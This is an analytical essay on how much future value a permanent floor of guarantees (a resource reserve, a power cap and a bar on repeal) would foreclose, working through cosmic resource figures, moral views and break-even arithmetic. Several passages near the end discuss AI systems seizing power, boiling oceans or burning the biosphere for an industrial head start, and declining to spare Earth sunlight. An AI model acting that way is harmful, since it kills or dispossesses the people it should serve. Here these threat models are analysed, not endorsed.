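# How much future value would a minimal floor of permanent guarantees foreclose?

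## What is a minimal floor, and what does it mean to foreclose value?

A minimal floor is a short list of permanent guarantees that every later arrangement of society must respect, with everything else left open. The idea comes up mostly in writing about advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI to bring extremely fast growth, give access to resources far beyond Earth, and perhaps concentrate great power in very few people. A floor would set the guarantees before that happens, so that people alive today could count on a decent share of the gains no matter who ended up in power.

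A permanent rule still applies in futures where dropping it would be better, and some of those futures are enormous. The value a floor forecloses is the value of what could have happened without it minus the value of what can happen with it. That difference might be negligible, or it might be most of the value the future could have held. Working out which requires some physics, some moral philosophy and a little accounting.

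### Three sample clauses

The closest thing to a published case for a floor is in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). They ask which policies would matter more than usual, on almost any political outlook, if machines surpassed people at nearly all mental work. One is universal benefit. Building such machines would expose everyone to some risk, including people who have never heard of AI, so fairness requires that everyone get something if it goes well. Another is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. If a tiny fraction of all resources would satisfy a value that few people oppose, that fraction should go to it. In a rich enough world, it hardly matters whether the rich give 1% or 10%, as long as they give something. For example, 5% of world output would pay every human $40,000 a year once the economy had grown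 to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

Bostrom and his co-authors offer these as directions for policy. A floor goes further and makes them permanent. Three sample clauses will stand in for the many that people might write:

- The reserve: a fixed stock of resources, enough for a good life for everyone now alive, which nobody may divert to another purpose.
- The cap: no person, company, state or AI system may ever hold more than a fixed share of total power.
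- The bar on repeal: no later generation may repeal or weaken the reserve or the cap.

Each resembles a current proposal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, ends with people holding permanent, tradable claims on resources in space. A reply from July 2026, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, objects that most people would sell. Ordinary Russians did so when they received shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, and within a decade a few buyers had control. The reply therefore proposes shares that nobody can sell, pledge or lease away, which is close to the reserve.

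In support of the cap, Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns more specifically that one country or company could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. The bar on repeal is an extreme case of entrenchment, the legal term for making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully.

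Proposed floors vary in how much they guarantee. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for preserving liberal institutions through the coming upheaval, which would guarantee far more than a floor of three clauses. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is closer to the minimum. It proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry an AI that enforces a universal code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. The paper suggests that this may be close to the least the world would have to make permanent to avoid catastrophe.

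### Why a guarantee could last

Arrangements meant to last forever have a poor record so far. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would remove most of the usual reasons such arrangements fail.

To last, an institution must preserve a record of its purpose, keep acting on that purpose, and survive its enemies. Digital storage with error correction and many scattered copies can preserve the record with almost no loss for millions or even billions of years. The record could be an entire AI system able to judge new cases, rather than a text such as a constitution, which later readers have to interpret. Human officials age, die and change their minds, but an institution staffed by AI could keep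 acting on its purpose by starting a fresh copy of the original system for each hard decision, or by taking a majority vote among many copies. It could survive its enemies if it began with uncontested economic and military dominance.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the points about memory and survival as solid. They are less sure about drift in an AI system's values, because nobody can list every source of it. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that just by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These judgments are about what people could build, not what they will build, and they assume that somebody works out how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims they are given.

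Their argument is a problem for the cap, because the surest way to keep a guarantee for a million years is to hand it to an institution that nobody can defeat, and the cap forbids such an institution. The nightwatchman proposal tries to get around this by giving the enforcer overwhelming strength but a very narrow job. Forethought treats the narrowness as decisive, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to the code.

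Lasting stability doesn't require a bar on repeal. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as a democratic vote. A bar on repeal would block even those changes, so a mistake couldn't be corrected.

### How much there is to lose

Cosmology sets the upper limit on future value. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses "affectable universe" to mean the region that something leaving Earth now could reach at up to the speed of light. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, and it holds roughly 20 billion galaxies with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in that region that a spacefaring civilisation could use.

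Nobody knows how much that is. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and both may be useless. The reachable volume also grows with the cube of a civilisation's top speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light it could reach only a thousandth as much. Bostrom and colleagues give a lower figure of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, which happens to match Ord's range when scaled down to that speed. All these estimates assume the standard model of cosmic expansion, and they would need recalculating if dark energy, the unknown driver of the acceleration, behaves differently from what that model assumes.

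Uncertainty about the endowment's size hardly matters for a loss that scales with it, since a 1% loss is still 1% if the endowment turns out smaller or larger. But the reserve is a fixed amount, so if the endowment is a thousand times smaller, the reserve takes up a thousand times larger share of it.

### A scale from 0 to 1

In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) measures the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has value 0. The best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, has value 1. Any other future is worth p if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future as good as a coin toss between the two is therefore worth 0.5, and any future worth more than that counts as mostly-great. Futures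 worse than extinction have negative value.

The scale measures how good prospects are, not which one people should choose. A person can rank a gamble above a safe option and still think it wrong to take that gamble with other people's lives. The scale assigns no numbers under moral views that leave some pairs of futures unranked.

MacAskill's scale can measure how much value a floor forecloses because it assigns the value 1 to a particular future, rather than to the best one still available. If a floor rules out that future, the best remaining future scores less than 1.

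A future's value depends heavily on the moral view used to assess it. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much, so a superb civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. On a bounded view, value approaches a maximum, so extra resources eventually add almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system, with no war and very little suffering. In one illustration, they value it at 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded ones. A 1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would then be a hundred times as good as that utopia on the unbounded view and one-eightieth as good on the bounded ones.

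A bounded view can still behave like a linear one if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including whatever lives beyond our reach. Humanity's contribution is then a very small part of the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The bounded views that behave differently from linear ones put the limit on the difference that humanity makes.

A separate question is whose wellbeing counts. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. The universe looks much the same everywhere on the largest scales, so twice the volume supports about twice the wellbeing, and value on this view is roughly linear in volume. On the person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and creating extra happy people adds nothing. An empty galaxy is then no loss to anybody, and the reserve protects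 a large part of what matters.

Space may matter even on the person-affecting view. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that how long people can live ultimately depends on usable energy, so a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. If those extra years count in full, resources matter almost linearly even for people already born. Delay also matters more on the person-affecting view than on the linear view, where thirty years is close to nothing. If a floor held up new medicine for thirty years while governments haggled over the floor, many people now alive would die waiting.

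### Three ways to lose value

On a linear view, the value of a good future is the amount of resources a civilisation reaches, times the share left free for the best uses, times the value it gets from each unit. A floor can cut into all of these. Let r be the share of resources it sets aside, d the share of reach it loses through delay or through caps on growth, and q the fraction by which it lowers the quality of everything else. The share of value kept is

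(1 − r)(1 − d)(1 − q)

When all three are small, the total loss is very nearly r + d + q, so the largest of them is roughly the total. Suppose the reserve takes a billionth of the endowment, the floor delays expansion by a year (about one part in 5 billion, on Ord's figures), and the quality of everything else falls by 1%. The total loss is then 1%, and the reserve and the delay together account for about a ten-millionth of that loss.

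This is awkward because r is easier to measure than q. The clause has to state the size of the reserve, but a definition can lower quality without the loss being obvious. The space-governance supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that advanced AI might have to do serious thinking before anyone could say exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A floor that fixed those definitions too early, and barred repeal, could exclude good ways of living that nobody has yet imagined, or allow bad ones. If the value of a future is a product of several factors, a single bad definition could raise q a lot.

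The formula overstates the loss from the reserve because it treats reserved resources as wasted, when people would be living good lives on them. If the reserve yields a fraction s of the value that the best use of those resources would have yielded, the loss is r(1 − s) rather than r.

A floor can also make d negative. Forethought would accept some delay in launching the first probes so that people can settle the nightwatchman's rules, and that delay counts as a loss. But the same rules would stop settlers from burning up stars in a race to claim territory, which in the worst case could use up much of the endowment. The gross loss from a floor counts only the value it rules out, while the net loss also subtracts the value it protects. If the net loss is negative, the floor is worth having on these grounds alone.

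### When a rule costs anything

A constraint is binding only if it changes what people would otherwise do. A rule that they would have followed anyway forecloses no value, provided that policing it uses no resources. If every civilisation capable of settling galaxies would look after the first eight billion people of its own accord, the reserve binds nowhere and the gross loss is zero, whatever the reserve's size on paper. But a binding constraint isn't necessarily harmful, since a cap may be there to stop a would-be dictator.

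The size of the loss depends on what it is measured against, because a rule can bind in some futures and not in others. MacAskill's illustrative figures are an 80% chance of surviving this century and an average value of 0.1 for the future if we do, which give the future an expected value of 0.08. A floor that takes 1% off the value of every future lowers the ceiling from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 0.01, but lowers the expected value by only 0.0008.

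A floor can also change one measure with little or no effect on the other. Suppose the best futures all need some vast project under a single command, which the cap forbids, and the cap changes nothing elsewhere. The ceiling drops, but expected value barely changes, because futures that good had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening. Or suppose the best futures would respect the floor anyway and it binds only in mediocre ones. Then the ceiling stays the same, and expected value rises or falls depending on whether the floor makes the mediocre futures better or worse. Expected value is the relevant measure for deciding whether to adopt a floor. The ceiling is mostly useful as a warning about how much might be at stake.

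### The break-even rule

Suppose good futures have probability p and are worth V on average, and everything else is worth about nothing. Without a floor, the expected value is pV. Now add a floor that costs a fraction f of the value of good futures and raises their probability to p′. The expected value becomes p′(1 − f)V, which is higher than before only if p′ is greater than p/(1 − f). So the floor pays for itself if it raises the probability of good futures by more than

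pf/(1 − f)

The table gives the required rise in percentage points.

| Cost to good futures (f) | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | impossible |

A floor that forecloses little value needs to do very little good to be worthwhile. One that forecloses a lot may not be worthwhile however well it works, because it can't raise the probability of a good future above 100%. Once f is larger than 1 − p, the floor forecloses more value than it can add. So the more confident someone is that the future will go well without a floor, the less value they should be willing to give up for one.

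The required rise depends on the assumption that all other futures are worth nothing. If they are instead worth a fraction b of a good one, and the floor doesn't change their value, the required rise becomes pf/(1 − f − b). With p at 50% and f at 1%, that is about half a percentage point if the other futures are worth nothing (b = 0), one point if they are half as good as a good future (b = 0.5), and a quarter of a point if they are as bad as a good future is good (b = −1).

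An invented example shows how to calculate f, the share of value foreclosed, on a linear view. The floor's reserve takes a millionth of the endowment. Arguments over the cap delay settlement by an unrealistically long 5 million years, which loses 0.1% of the reachable galaxies. The bar on repeal makes some mistakes permanent and everything else 2% worse. The share of value kept is 0.999999 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.979, so f is 2.1%. If good futures have a 40% chance without the floor, the floor has to raise that chance by about 0.86 percentage points to break even.

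Suppose the cap makes a seizure of power less likely, raising the chance of a good future from 40% to 42%. Expected value then rises from 0.400V to 0.411V. The gross cost is about 0.008V and the extra chance of a good future is worth about 0.020V, so the net cost is about −0.011V. If the frozen mistakes instead make everything else 10% worse rather than 2%, the required rise in that chance increases to about 4.5 points. The two-point improvement is then too small, and expected value falls to 0.378V, with the reserve and the delay unchanged.

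## What share of the reachable universe would a good life for everyone now alive take?

A reserve of a millionth of the endowment, as in the example above, would be about 20,000 galaxies, far more than eight billion people need for a good life. How much they need depends on what the reserve is meant to guarantee, and the resources needed for different possible guarantees vary by a factor of more than 10^30.

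Energy is the easiest resource to count, and a rich enough civilisation could use it to make most other things. Ord puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10^26 watts and the output of all the stars in the affectable universe at about 4 × 10^46 watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

A good life takes more than staying alive. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman estimates what Earth alone could supply. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would give each person roughly a million watts, several hundred times what the average person uses now. If robots and computers became as energy-efficient as bodies and brains, that could run 10,000 human-sized robots per person, or AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains. Hiring that much skilled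 mental work at today's wages would cost about $50 billion a year for each person.

A more generous guarantee would also leave Earth its sunlight. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with orbiting solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) would have to leave a gap for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the loss at 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, but argues that an AI indifferent to people wouldn't give up even that much.

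The table gives the cost of each guarantee for eight billion people.

| Guarantee | Total needed | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough energy to run each human body | 8 × 10^11 watts | 2 × 10^-15 | 2 × 10^-35 |
| A megawatt each | 8 × 10^15 watts | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-31 |
| Earth keeps its sunlight | 1.8 × 10^17 watts | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-30 |
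| Nobody touches the Sun | 4 × 10^26 watts | all of it | 10^-20 |
| A star each | 8 billion stars | more than all of it | about 10^-11 |
| A galaxy each | 8 billion galaxies | more than all of it | 40% |

The first four rows give shares of starlight, and the last two give shares of the number of stars or galaxies. The figure for giving each person a star assumes 10^21 stars, the low end of Ord's range. With 10^23 stars, the share would be a hundred times smaller.

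### How the wording changes the cost

Changing "star" to "galaxy" multiplies the share required by about 50 billion, and even "galaxy" is ambiguous because galaxies vary enormously in size. There are enough galaxies for everyone to have one. But on Ord's figures, all the starlight in the affectable universe is only about a billion times the Milky Way's, so giving each person a galaxy as bright as ours would take eight times that starlight. Nor could everyone have a galaxy they could visit and return from. Even at the speed of light, a round trip is possible only within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region that holds about 2 billion galaxies.

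A promise that Earth keeps its sunlight has a similar problem, because two designs that let through very different amounts of light would both satisfy it. The figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 assumes that the swarm has a gap that follows Earth around its orbit. Such a gap is possible but difficult, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, and their waste heat would cook the planet unless somebody aimed it carefully. The simpler design leaves a whole ring open along the plane of Earth's orbit, which would let through about 4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's light, roughly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap.

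A permanent guarantee of power also has to outlast the Sun, which has about 5 billion years left. Supplying a megawatt to everyone now alive for a trillion years would take about 2.5 × 10^35 joules. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, far more than nuclear reactions in stars release. At that efficiency, the whole supply would need less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. The engineering may never work that well, but even at a thousandth of that efficiency, the supply would need less than the mass of the Moon.

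The total resources available matter much more for some guarantees than for others. If people never leave the Milky Way, which has about 100 billion stars, giving everyone now alive a star would take 8% of them, while giving everyone a megawatt would still take almost none of the galaxy's power.

### What a galaxy might sell for

One way to picture these quantities is by their price at auction. An average distant galaxy might sell for roughly $250 to $25,000, in money invested in the stock market today and left to grow until the sale. The upper figure divides all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, among 20 billion galaxies. Counting only assets that people could readily invest, about $260 trillion, lowers it to $13,000. The lower figure uses 1% of the world's assets, based on a guess that a later government would probably call the sale unfair and reverse it if buyers got every galaxy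 for less.

*If the stars were given out today* divides the stars in proportion to current wealth, which it takes to be $450 trillion. If people settle the whole affectable universe, a dollar gets about 4.4 million stars, so one star for every person alive would cost about $1,800 in total. If they settle only the Milky Way, a single star costs about $4,500, and the total rises to about $36 trillion.

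Dividing the Milky Way's stars by wealth would give people worth less than $10,000, about 40% of the population, an average of only a sixth of a star each. If the whole affectable universe were shared this way, they would each get, on average, about 3% as many stars as the Milky Way contains.

These prices are a poor guide to foreclosed value because they depend on what people with money today would pay. Somebody who plans an ordinary life on Earth might pay almost nothing for a galaxy 10 billion light years away, and the billions of billions of people who might live there cannot bid. The estimates also assume that today's owners could keep their share of the world's wealth through an economic upheaval larger than any in history. Many owners would probably lose their share to managers, newer companies or governments long before the auction.

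### How much one person could use

A megawatt each would satisfy people almost completely if their interests run into diminishing returns early. The principle of epsilon-magnanimity applies only to interests like that. Bostrom and colleagues show how it would work in a "cornucopia", their name for an extremely rich world, by imagining a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As it gets richer, discouraging factory farming eventually becomes so cheap that even slight concern for animals is enough reason to do it, though a planner with no such concern never would.

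They also give an argument from moral uncertainty. If honouring a moral claim takes very few resources, someone who thinks the claim is probably mistaken still has reason to honour it. So even people who would rather use every galaxy for something else have reason to support a reserve. But the argument works only if a small, fixed amount of resources can satisfy the claim.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already questioned whether personal interests are like that. He accepted that money stops helping fairly quickly today, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But a civilisation able to settle other galaxies might turn resources into larger minds as well as longer lives, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the benefit of additional healthy years or mental powers must fall off sharply.

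Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how one individual could use so much. A mind running on computer hardware might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Doubling the speed would at first take about twice as much hardware, so the benefit would grow almost in proportion to the hardware. Further increases would become much harder only near the limits of the technology. If a digital mind could run at human speed on 20 watts, the power a brain uses, and its power use rose in proportion to its speed, a megawatt would give it 50,000 years of experience a year.

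Larger minds could use even more. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. But they warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy personal identity. If so, a person now alive could gain only so much by enlarging their mind, because past some point somebody else would be enjoying the resources.

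Waiting could get more computation from the same reserve. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computation as now. This is an upper limit, since hardware may not work reliably in such cold, and some physicists dispute the strategy. But if even part of this gain is achievable, energy that people can save for later is worth much more than a steady supply they must use as it arrives.

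People can have enough for a good life and still benefit from having more, so Bostrom's point doesn't increase the resources a good life requires. It matters mainly for guarantees that promise each person as much as they could use, or an equal share of everything. Equal shares would give each person two and a half galaxies and leave nothing unreserved. The point also affects how willingly people would settle for a small reserve. Accepting a megawatt means giving up very little if a person's interests are soon satisfied, but almost everything if they could use a galaxy.

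### When descendants are entitled too

All the figures so far are for a fixed list of people. The share of the reachable universe needed depends more on whether the guarantee extends to their descendants than on almost any choice about its size.

Suppose everyone ever born is entitled to a star, and a population of ten billion grows by 1% a year. All 10^21 stars would be taken in about 2,550 years. If there were 10^23 stars, they would last only about 460 years longer. The promise would fail well before then, because nothing could have travelled more than 2,550 light years from Earth in the first 2,550 years, and the Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light years across. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a population growing at any constant positive rate eventually outruns it.

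A smaller entitlement doesn't help for long. With the same growth, a megawatt each would take the Sun's whole output after about 2,450 years and all the starlight in the affectable universe after about 7,100. That is less than three times as long as a star each would last, though a megawatt is nearly twenty orders of magnitude less power.

Digital minds could cause this much sooner, since they can copy themselves. If there were ten billion of them and their number doubled every year, they would be entitled to 10^21 stars after 37 years. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds qualify and can multiply freely, equal payments have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to how much each recipient benefits would be no better for humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive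 for a year.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough to support it. While the economy is growing, society could allow some births without an endowment, provided the population grew no faster than the economy. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept such restrictions for humans in the same position, though they may look unfair to digital minds. If parents could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would limit how often they did it.

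The reserve defined earlier avoids the problem by covering only people now alive. This limit is less arbitrary if the reserve is compensation for the risks of building advanced AI. Those people's children could inherit shares, but the shares would shrink. If each person's megawatt passed to descendants whose numbers grew by 1% a year, then after a little over 900 years each descendant's share would be less than the 100 watts a body needs. With steady population growth, a reserve of fixed total size can't guarantee a fixed amount to every later person.

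Setting aside a fixed percentage of resources is another way to limit what the guarantees take. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into wellbeing, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the last option is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% would be astronomical wealth.

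A reserve of 0.01% is enormous by the standards of the table. It contains 2 million galaxies, or at least 12 million stars for each person now alive. Yet if good futures have a 50% chance without the reserve, it has to raise that chance by only 0.005 percentage points to meet the break-even rule, even if everything in it goes to waste.

A percentage doesn't guarantee anyone a particular amount. While people have only Earth's sunlight to share, 0.01% of it is about 2,500 watts each, not much more than the average person uses today. A fixed amount per person, with a percentage added once the economy is large enough, would cover both the early and later years. But population growth would still shrink each person's share of the percentage, unless only the original beneficiaries and their heirs could claim it.

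### Why the share is larger early on

The guarantee would take 2 × 10^-31 of the affectable universe, but humanity doesn't start out with 20 billion galaxies. It now uses about 12 trillion watts, and a megawatt for each person would be more than 600 times that, or 4% of the sunlight reaching Earth. The guarantee therefore can't take effect until the economy has grown several hundredfold.

Resources are also more valuable early on, because they can be used to produce more resources. *The industrial explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. Land, water or energy set aside for people at the start of that growth could have been used to start a much larger industry. The page on If Anyone Builds It makes this point about an AI that begins on Earth. The AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into spacecraft, so leaving Earth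 alone would delay it.

The same conflict could arise with an AI that was on humanity's side. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that faithfully pursues as much human value as possible. Its first resources would be limited, every delay would waste energy elsewhere in the universe, and the people alive at the time would be using resources that could speed up its expansion.

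*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AI systems seized power, keeping humans physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would use up well under a billionth of the resources the expansion could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than keeping people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Storing everyone as digital copies might take about a trillionth, but many people would regard that as death. The physical demands would be similar for a government or a company.

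These are one person's guesses about an industry that doesn't exist. Still, they suggest that delay matters more than the reserved sunlight. By Ord's figure, a one-month delay loses about 1.7 × 10^-11 of the affectable universe. That is about twice the share needed to give everyone a star, and nearly four billion billion times the share needed to leave Earth its sunlight. A floor that protects people during early growth could therefore take up much more than its stated reserve, but still only a tiny share of the total.

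*But why would the AI kill us* argues that burning the biosphere would provide an early boost of energy, and that the time saved could mean reaching more galaxies. Its figure, given from memory, is that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. If that's right, burning every living thing would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight.

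A month's delay is trivial for civilisation as a whole but could be decisive for one AI system in a race. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that if several AI systems were competing and couldn't coordinate, any one that spared people might lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the others. This favours a guarantee that binds all the competitors at once, since each would then lose the same month.

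### The dispute over dismantling the Sun

The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years, so whether to leave it alone is the largest of the early decisions. People who want to dismantle it argue that little of it does anything useful, since less than 0.1% of the mass of stars ever becomes starlight, according to Ord. A civilisation could lift gas out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, or drop it into a black hole for a much higher yield. On this view, letting the Sun burn is the irreversible choice, because it uses up hydrogen that could have been stored for later. An artificial lamp using less than a billionth of the Sun's output could keep Earth looking and feeling much the same.

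Opponents reply that many people want to live under the real Sun, and so will many of their children. They doubt that any reasonably democratic society would vote to replace it. They also see no reason to hurry. A thousandth of the Sun's mass, about the mass of Jupiter, would supply an enormous industry, and a civilisation that wanted more could dismantle Alpha Centauri, where nobody lives. Taking the Sun apart would also be slow or very energy-intensive, since pulling its matter free of its own gravity would take as much energy as it now emits in tens of millions of years.

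The loss from keeping the Sun depends mostly on whether doing so would delay the first long-distance spacecraft. If they leave on time either way, keeping the Sun untouched for ever gives up 10^-20 of the affectable universe's starlight. If protecting the Sun delays them by a year, we lose as much as if we gave up 20 billion Suns. Dismantling the Sun would be slow, which suggests that the spacecraft are more likely to leave on time, at least if the rule allows people to collect sunlight and take material from elsewhere in the solar system.

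A possible compromise is to remove about two-thirds of the Sun's mass and use mirrors to keep Earth bright. The remainder would be a red dwarf, a small, dim star that could burn for trillions of years, so Earth would have sunlight long after the Sun would otherwise have died.

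## How much is lost when expansion starts later?

Other parts of a floor, as well as protecting the Sun, could delay the first long-distance spacecraft, so a lot depends on how much value delay loses. One well-known estimate is that each second of delay loses 10^29 potential lives. Another is that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the total value. The two estimates agree to within a factor of about five, although they seem to contradict each other.

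### Counting lives by the second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that energy from the stars that could have supported people is already going to waste. He estimated the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and is a small part of what we could reach.

1. The supercluster holds about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so all the stars together could power 10^55.
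3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. The stars could therefore run about 10^38 human minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, which gives roughly 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom's second estimate excludes simulated people. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10^13 potential lives.

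Both estimates assume these lives would be worth living. Counting their absence as a loss also assumes that a life matters just as much when many others exist, and as much later as now. Bostrom thought the last two assumptions could be weakened. For example, if variety is part of what makes a future good, extra people may add less and less variety, but the conclusion holds as long as some significant part of value keeps increasing with the number of people.

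Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favour expanding as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the starting date by only years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The 10 million figure follows if a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years, since 1% of that is 10 million.

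He defined existential risk as the risk of extinction, or of anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A sufficiently bad floor would fit that definition. So his argument allows a very long delay to get a floor right, but it also implies that a serious permanent mistake in the floor would be as grave as the disasters it is meant to prevent.

### Why galaxies slip out of reach

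The space between galaxies is expanding, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. On a map that stretches along with space, distant galaxies stay at fixed points. Light now crosses one light year of this map each year. When distances have doubled, light will cross only half a light year of the map each year, and after another doubling only a quarter. In the standard model of cosmology, distances eventually double every 12 billion years, so these shrinking steps add up to a finite total, which is 16.5 billion light years of the map for light that leaves today.

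Each year of delay shrinks the radius of the affectable universe by one light year, or one part in 16.5 billion, and its volume by about three times that share. Ord rounds the loss of volume to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. Galaxies move out of reach in clumps, because gravity holds groups and clusters together. It also holds together our Local Group of 55 galaxies, which will stay within reach after everything else has gone.

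The table gives Ord's figures for longer delays. The last column applies the break-even rule on a linear view, assuming a 50% chance of a good future without the delay.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Rise in the chance of a good future that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 point |
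| 1 billion years | 20% | 12.5 points |
| 10 billion years | 80% | impossible |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group | impossible |

The shares are nearly the same for any travel speed above about 2% of the speed of light, although slower spacecraft reach fewer galaxies. The figures apply to a late start followed by unrestricted expansion, and a permanent cap on growth can give very different results.

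### The same loss in two forms

Losing three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, sounds appalling, but by Ord's figure it is only one part in 5 billion. Bostrom's figure is also small as a proportion. The Virgo Supercluster could support 10^45 lives over a billion years, so the 10^29 lost in one second are about one part in 30 million billion. Over a year, the loss is one part in a billion, five times Ord's figure.

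People react differently to the numbers because they compare them with different things. The figure of 10^29 is overwhelming compared with the eight billion people now alive, but almost nothing compared with everything that could still happen.

For most decisions about a floor, the share of future value lost is the right number to use. Both the loss from delay and the benefit of a better chance of a good future grow with the size of the future, so the size cancels out. Suppose governments' negotiations over a floor delay expansion by thirty years. On Bostrom's count, that forgoes about 3 × 10^37 lives. On Ord's figures, the floor makes up for this if it raises the chance of a good future from 50% to 50.0000003%. Ord likewise argues that delaying spacecraft by a year is worthwhile if it improves their speed, their chance of being launched at all or the quality of what people do when they arrive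 by one part in 5 billion.

The absolute number matters when the benefit doesn't grow with the size of the future. Suppose delaying expansion by one second would save a billion people now alive and change nothing else. On a linear total view, this would be a terrible trade, because it would lose 10^29 possible lives to save 10^9 actual ones. Anyone who would still save the billion people either rejects that view or doesn't rely on it alone.

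### Starlight that nobody uses

Ord's yearly figure counts the galaxies that become unreachable. It leaves out the energy that the remaining galaxies use up before anyone gets there, which is the waste Bostrom had in mind.

How much the burning of stars matters depends on which energy sources a civilisation can use. If starlight is the only useful one, a year's delay loses about as much from stars burning as from the loss of galaxies, because a year is also about one part in 5 billion of the Sun's remaining life. Counting both losses would then roughly double Ord's figure. The exact amount depends on the mix of stars, since the brightest burn out much sooner than the Sun and red dwarfs much later.

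But a civilisation that got its energy by dropping matter into black holes would lose far less. In a year, the Sun turns only about one part in 14 trillion of its mass into light. If nearly all the rest remains useful, a year's delay loses nearly 3,000 times less to burning stars than to receding galaxies. Ord therefore expects the wasted starlight to be insignificant if people can harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter.

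### If dark energy is weakening

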